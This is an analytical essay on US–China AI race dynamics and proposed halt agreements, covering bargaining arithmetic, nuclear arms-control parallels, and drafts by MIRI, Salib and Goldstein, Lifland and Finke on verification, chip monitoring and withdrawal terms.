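The example so far treats the halt as a single decision, but the leader keeps moving during it. If the leader is 8 months ahead and the rival halts for 12 months, the leader will be 20 months ahead when the rival restarts. If AI tools double the speed of the leader's research during that year, it will do 24 months of work at the rival's old pace and be 32 months ahead.

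A rival that has fallen that far behind has little leverage. Suppose its chance of winning a new race drops from 20 to 5 percent. Racing is now worth −74 to the rival, while staying halted and receiving nothing is worth −65. The rival would stay halted even if the leader broke every promise, and the leader would know this. In this example, the threat to restart is no longer credible once the rival's chance of winning falls below 12.5 percent.

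The compensation therefore has to arrive while the rival can still race. Stafford and Trager's arrangement meets this condition automatically, because the leader gives up an old discovery whenever it makes a new one.

The same arithmetic gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead first and negotiate afterwards. If the rival's chance of winning were already below one in eight, it would accept a one-sided halt without getting anything in return. *Pause from Behind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that a country that cannot win should stop and at least make losing safer. In May 2026 its author mostly withdrew the argument, partly because a short pause seemed unlikely to make AI safe enough.

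Waiting until the rival's position is hopeless has other problems. The leader has to race to build such a lead, which is dangerous, and the rival has to agree that it is losing. Roussel and colleagues' model also suggests that a rival far behind may take more risks rather than fewer. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a losing rival's AI could cause a catastrophe of its own. If it could, the rival also has a selfish reason to stop.

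### Why extra warheads are different

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra warheads add little once a country can strike back after an attack. A nuclear power can therefore fall behind in numbers without losing much security. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the larger arsenal at different times, but neither could safely attack the other. Stafford and Trager argue that this allowed the two to stop adding warheads and agree to cut back to about 6,000 each.

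In the example, a nuclear power that froze its arsenal for a year would have almost the same bargaining position at the end, so it could wait to see whether the other side kept its promise. A country that froze its AI work could lose most of its bargaining position in that year.

This contrast applies to states that already have a secure deterrent. The race to build the first bomb was more like the AI race, because a country that stopped just short of a bomb got almost none of the benefit. This is one reason the order of steps mattered so much in the Baruch Plan.

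A secure nuclear deterrent might still make an AI halt easier to accept. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect China from invasion even after it lost an AI race, then the harm from losing might be much less than 50. In the example, the rival would halt alone without compensation if that harm were less than about 15. If AI could defeat China's deterrent, or if Chinese leaders thought it could, the harm would be much greater than 50.

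### What the models leave out

The worked example assumes that both sides comply. Cheating matters much less to a leader in a one-sided halt than in a mutual one. If the rival secretly continues while the leader is still developing, the leader is roughly back in the original race, worth 16, minus whatever it paid. If the leader has also halted, it could end up in the position of the abandoned rival, at −65. That is one reason a government worried about Chinese cheating would prefer a one-sided halt, and why a mutual halt needs much better verification.

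Stafford and Trager allow for some cheating. In one version the rival can research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. A deal is still possible in both, but under fewer conditions. They find that a rival gains less from secret research when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do great harm, so their bargain would be weakest when both sides think the breakthrough is close.

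Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker whose goals never change. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government facing an election every four years may not do what is best for the country in the long run. This problem is worst for promises that must last decades. If each of three successive administrations has a 70 percent chance of honouring a promise to China, the chance that all three do is 34 percent, barely enough for the rival in the example to accept. An American assurance to South Korea weakened after a single election, when Carter replaced Ford.

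Neither model includes war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts it as one of three dangers of racing, alongside losing the race and losing control of the AI. Miles Brundage warns in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Adding this risk to the example would make racing worse for both sides and so make a halt more attractive, unless the halt itself caused that fear, since a rival that stopped while the leader pulled further ahead might have more reason to attack.

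*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models sabotage and pre-emptive strikes between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries sabotage each other even though both would gain more from cooperation, and the possibility of a first strike makes things worse. Root finds conditions in which they might cooperate only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

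The example also assumes that both sides know the odds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that learning about a rival's abilities can raise or lower the danger. States may compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut more corners if they discover they are close. Inspections to verify an AI halt would reveal this kind of information, so they could make a deal safer or give a side that learns it is nearly level a reason to break it.

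## Draft AI agreements that stage or equalise the obligations

A rival that halts alone needs its compensation early, while it could still resume development. In four proposals from 2025 and 2026, researchers address this by having the United States and China stop together or the United States stop first. Neither government has adopted any of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), official talks on AI had produced few tangible results by mid-November.

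The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt development everywhere in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In October 2026 Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI to win a limit that binds both countries. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate, a position Lifland (2026) set out on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end in a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit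 Frontier AI*.

| Proposal | Who stops or slows | Who moves first | What China gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Both countries and every other member | Both together | An American halt, and continued use of its own models and chips |
| Salib and Goldstein | Both countries | Both together, under an American threat | Relief from throttling |
| Lifland | The United States, then both | The United States | An American pause before China concedes anything |
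| Finke | All signatories, assumed to be NATO members and China | All together | An American limit, with a fixed date for reviewing it |

### Both countries halt together

Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. This limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

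The proposed halt would give up the American lead, which its authors accept. They think the lead adds little safety, because a lone American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They want the halt to continue until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades.

An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), compared an international halt with a US government project to win the race and control AI development worldwide, a scenario based on the writing of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under the US project and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and a reader who thinks AI is easier to control would rate the US project differently.

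Equal limits would preserve the American lead. When the halt began, American companies would have better models and far more chips, and could keep using both, while Chinese models stayed roughly seven months behind. Beijing could reasonably object, but a fixed gap would hurt China less than a growing one. The lead matters most if AI speeds up its own improvement, which a halt is meant to prevent. The draft also contains no ratio like Japan's 60 percent for nationalists to resent. If China still refused, the United States could offer it older American models, much as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, without allowing any new training.

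### Six stages without dates

Scher and colleagues sketch how the two governments might reach such an agreement, though they call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on AI and renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and announce major training runs in advance.
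3. The governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on safety, unemployment and the other problems superintelligence would bring.
6. Development resumes under international safeguards.

None of the stages has a date. The lack of dates did great harm after 1919, because Germany had already disarmed while it waited for the others to do the same. Under this draft, neither country gives up any development until the fourth stage, when both do, so a delay would leave them racing but would not leave one of them exposed.

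The second stage is the hardest for China, because it would have to disclose its data centres while American officials were still trying to cut off their supply of chips. Trump and Xi have already agreed on an incident channel, which is part of this stage, but not on disclosures. China would be more likely to accept disclosures if Washington relaxed some controls at the same time.

### Counting chips and checking research

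Once the agreement took effect, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start with the largest clusters:

- on the first day, those above 10,000 H100s;
- by the tenth day, those above 1,000;
- by the hundredth day, those above 100;
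- within two years, all the rest.

The order is based on how quickly clusters of each size could break the rules. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in under three hours, while 16 of them would need two years. The schedule also keeps the interim period short, because both countries would open their most dangerous sites on the same day. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allowed 120 days to bring in everything.

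Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the two governments might dispute the number of chips in China from the start.

Software progress is harder still to verify. Limiting computing power alone would not be enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence, and proposes checking compliance by interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. It describes this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only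 methods on an agreed list.

A large project would probably not stay secret under these rules, but a small one might. If a hidden team kept reducing the computation it needed at the historical pace for three years, it would need 27 times less, so 16 chips could match a run at today's limit in 27 days instead of two years. A small team would probably progress more slowly, because it could test its ideas only on small clusters. Undetected research would therefore weaken the agreement over several years, giving officials some time to lower the thresholds if they notice.

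A more basic weakness in the draft's inspection rules is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. The earlier version had a 15-member council that approved inspections by majority vote. That would prevent a single country from blocking an inspection, but it revives the Soviet objection of 1946 that a hostile majority might decide. The two strongest countries are more likely to sign the consensus version. Each would also run its own intelligence effort, and if one refused an inspection, the other would at least know where to look.

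### Why the draft departs from the non-proliferation model

The NPT limits the spread of a weapon that some countries already had. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so Scher and colleagues see no reason to exempt anyone. They also think failures like the NPT's would be intolerable in an agreement on superintelligence. The world survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside the treaty or after leaving it, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. The NPT forbids the nuclear powers to help others get the bomb, but it does not oblige them to help stop anyone from building one. Members of the proposed coalition would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

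MIRI describes penalising countries that stay out of the coalition by banning imports of their AI services and sales to them of AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members would also forbid their own citizens to help banned research abroad, including through funding or teaching. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and access to the coalition's computers. The United States, China and their suppliers could probably enforce the restrictions together, since one Dutch company makes all the most advanced chipmaking machines and one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading chips.

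The United States and China would still have special privileges, including a veto over the coalition's technical body. Washington and Moscow managed non-proliferation in a similar way, but the United States and China would have a stronger case for asking other countries to cooperate because they would have stopped too.

The last resort is much less believable. The draft lets members sabotage or bomb facilities if they have credible evidence that another state is building superintelligence, and it asks the others not to treat this as aggression. The threat might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. The agreement between them would therefore have to depend on each wanting it to last.

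### Threatening to throttle China

Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to bring China into a mutual deal. Throttling means holding back Chinese AI, as chip controls do. Their title describes the exchange as throttling for pacing.

Chip controls would become compellence rather than brute force if China could have them lifted by agreeing to a limit that also bound the United States. Amodei's plan keeps the controls in place during talks and lets American companies set their own pace. This arrangement would answer complaints about both points, because China would know what it had to do to have the controls lifted, and the United States would have to comply too.

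The threat also raises what the United States can expect to gain without a deal. In the invented example used earlier, a race was worth 16 to the leader and −56 to the rival, and a mutual halt was worth −4 to each. If throttling cut the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 10 percent, the race would be worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50) − 40 = 28 to the leader and −68 to the rival. China would become keener on a halt, but it was already willing. The United States was the side refusing, and it would become less willing.

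In the more dangerous version of the example, where a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, throttling raises the race's value to the leader only from −38 to −29, still much worse than a halt. The threat is therefore useful to an American government that already fears a race and needs to persuade China. A government that does not fear a race would probably just throttle.

The threat must also be credible. China retaliated so effectively in the 2025 trade war that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. When Washington threatened penalties in July 2026 over the copying of American models, Beijing promised "all necessary measures", a sharper response than it gave to new tariffs, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*.

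The administration tightened the controls just before the November summit. The new rule covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the rule came after months of delay, partly because Trump wanted good relations with Xi.

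China must also believe that the pressure would end if it complied. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, and a president cannot simply bargain away controls that Congress has written into law. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but calls something in between more likely. Salib and Goldstein's exchange requires strict enforcement followed by real bargaining, so an in-between policy would make both the threat and the promise less believable.

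If relief from throttling meant selling chips, the leader would be taking the step that is hard to reverse, while China could resume racing the day after a shipment arrived. The approach that worked for Ukraine's warheads would help here. Chips would arrive in small batches as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limit. Scher and colleagues mention another safeguard, locks that disable new chips unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Washington could then withdraw its concession if China withdrew its own, but Chinese officials would want the same power over American chips.

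### Pausing first as a signal

Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He offers two models for the deal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and the MIRI draft. The United States would move to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China, and work to slow China down.

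MIRI's researchers and Lifland agree that a pause by the leader alone cannot solve the problem. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The first pause he proposes is meant to start a negotiation, but it is unclear whether Beijing would learn anything from it.

A signal is convincing if an insincere government would be unwilling to send it. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a weak signal by this standard. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that such a delay, if research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay would therefore hardly reduce the American lead. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed would do more, but the modelling suggests it would delay the full automation of AI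 research by only about two months. These estimates come from people who want a longer slowdown, and they have wide margins of error.

A real pause in research would require the United States to give up more, so Chinese officials would have more reason to believe it. They have read American calls for restraint as attempts to keep the lead, which would be hard to argue if a pause visibly shortened it.

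If the United States paused and China kept up its present pace, the American lead would shrink by about one month for each month of the pause. A three-month pause with no Chinese response would reduce a seven-month lead to about four months. The United States would still have its advantage in chips, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have nothing new to copy. The United States could then restart, knowing that China was unwilling to reciprocate. American officials never learned whether the Soviet Union would reciprocate in 1946 because they never made a comparable offer.

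A short pause carries limited risk, but a pause would be a bad bet if it had no end date or if China were much closer behind than Washington thinks. A political movement that had fought for the pause might also resist ending it. Washington could reduce these risks by announcing the pause's length in advance and stating what China would have to do for it to be extended, such as halting training runs above a certain size.

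Beijing would also have to be able to verify the pause, which is hard from outside a data centre. Leaks and journalists would help, since American companies are poor at keeping secrets, and the United States could invite Chinese inspectors to a few idle training clusters. The pause should start quickly after the announcement, to avoid a rush like the one before the nuclear test moratorium of 1958.

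Lifland wants the United States to slow China only if talks fail, but it is already slowing China. If it paused research while tightening chip controls, Chinese officials could easily conclude that only the pause was temporary. One natural step would be to suspend the November rule for the length of the pause. The United States would be giving up more, but its offer would be more convincing.

### What happens to the gap when the limits end

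An agreement that treats both countries equally may still leave them unequal when it ends. Finke reviewed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train a model. During those years a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end the agreement. The ozone treaties were phased in a similar way, with a general commitment to research in 1985 and binding cuts two years later, but Finke would impose the restrictions from the start.

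Finke expects a country's reasons for joining to depend heavily on the gap between the United States and China, which he puts at about seven months. He does not estimate what the gap would be at the end of the agreement. If the agreement limited only computing power, China could fall further behind even if the limit were equal. If methods kept improving at the historical rate, the same amount of computation would be about 240 times as effective after five years. The country with more chips could run more experiments, so it would probably find more of those improvements.

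If the limit disappeared overnight, the United States could immediately use all its extra chips to train much larger models. Finke instead expects gradual increases. Each new limit would apply equally to both countries, so extra chips would make less difference to the size of a single model. At a limit of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI threshold, 100,000 H100s could train a model of the maximum size in about 12 days, which is within reach of either country. The MIRI draft also restricts research, and it lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for resuming. If China had a real share in that project, the gap between the two countries when the halt ended would matter much less.

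Another drawback of a fixed term is that companies expecting no renewal would spend the last year buying chips and preparing large training runs. But a fixed term gives China some leverage, because China could refuse to renew an agreement that had worked against it. The non-nuclear states gave up that kind of leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the NPT permanent.

The two proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a country would have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over before leaving. The other members could still attack any superintelligence project it started afterwards. This would stop either side from using the agreement to prepare a sprint, but China and the United States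 would each have to decide before joining whether they could trust the other for decades. The US economy also depends more than China's on the chips each country would have to give up.

Finke's easier exit would probably attract more governments but protect them less. With a seven-month lead and four months' notice, the United States could respond to a Chinese withdrawal and still be ahead. China would have no such margin if the United States left first, so it would have more reason to insist on a long notice period, or on being compensated before the agreement could be ended.
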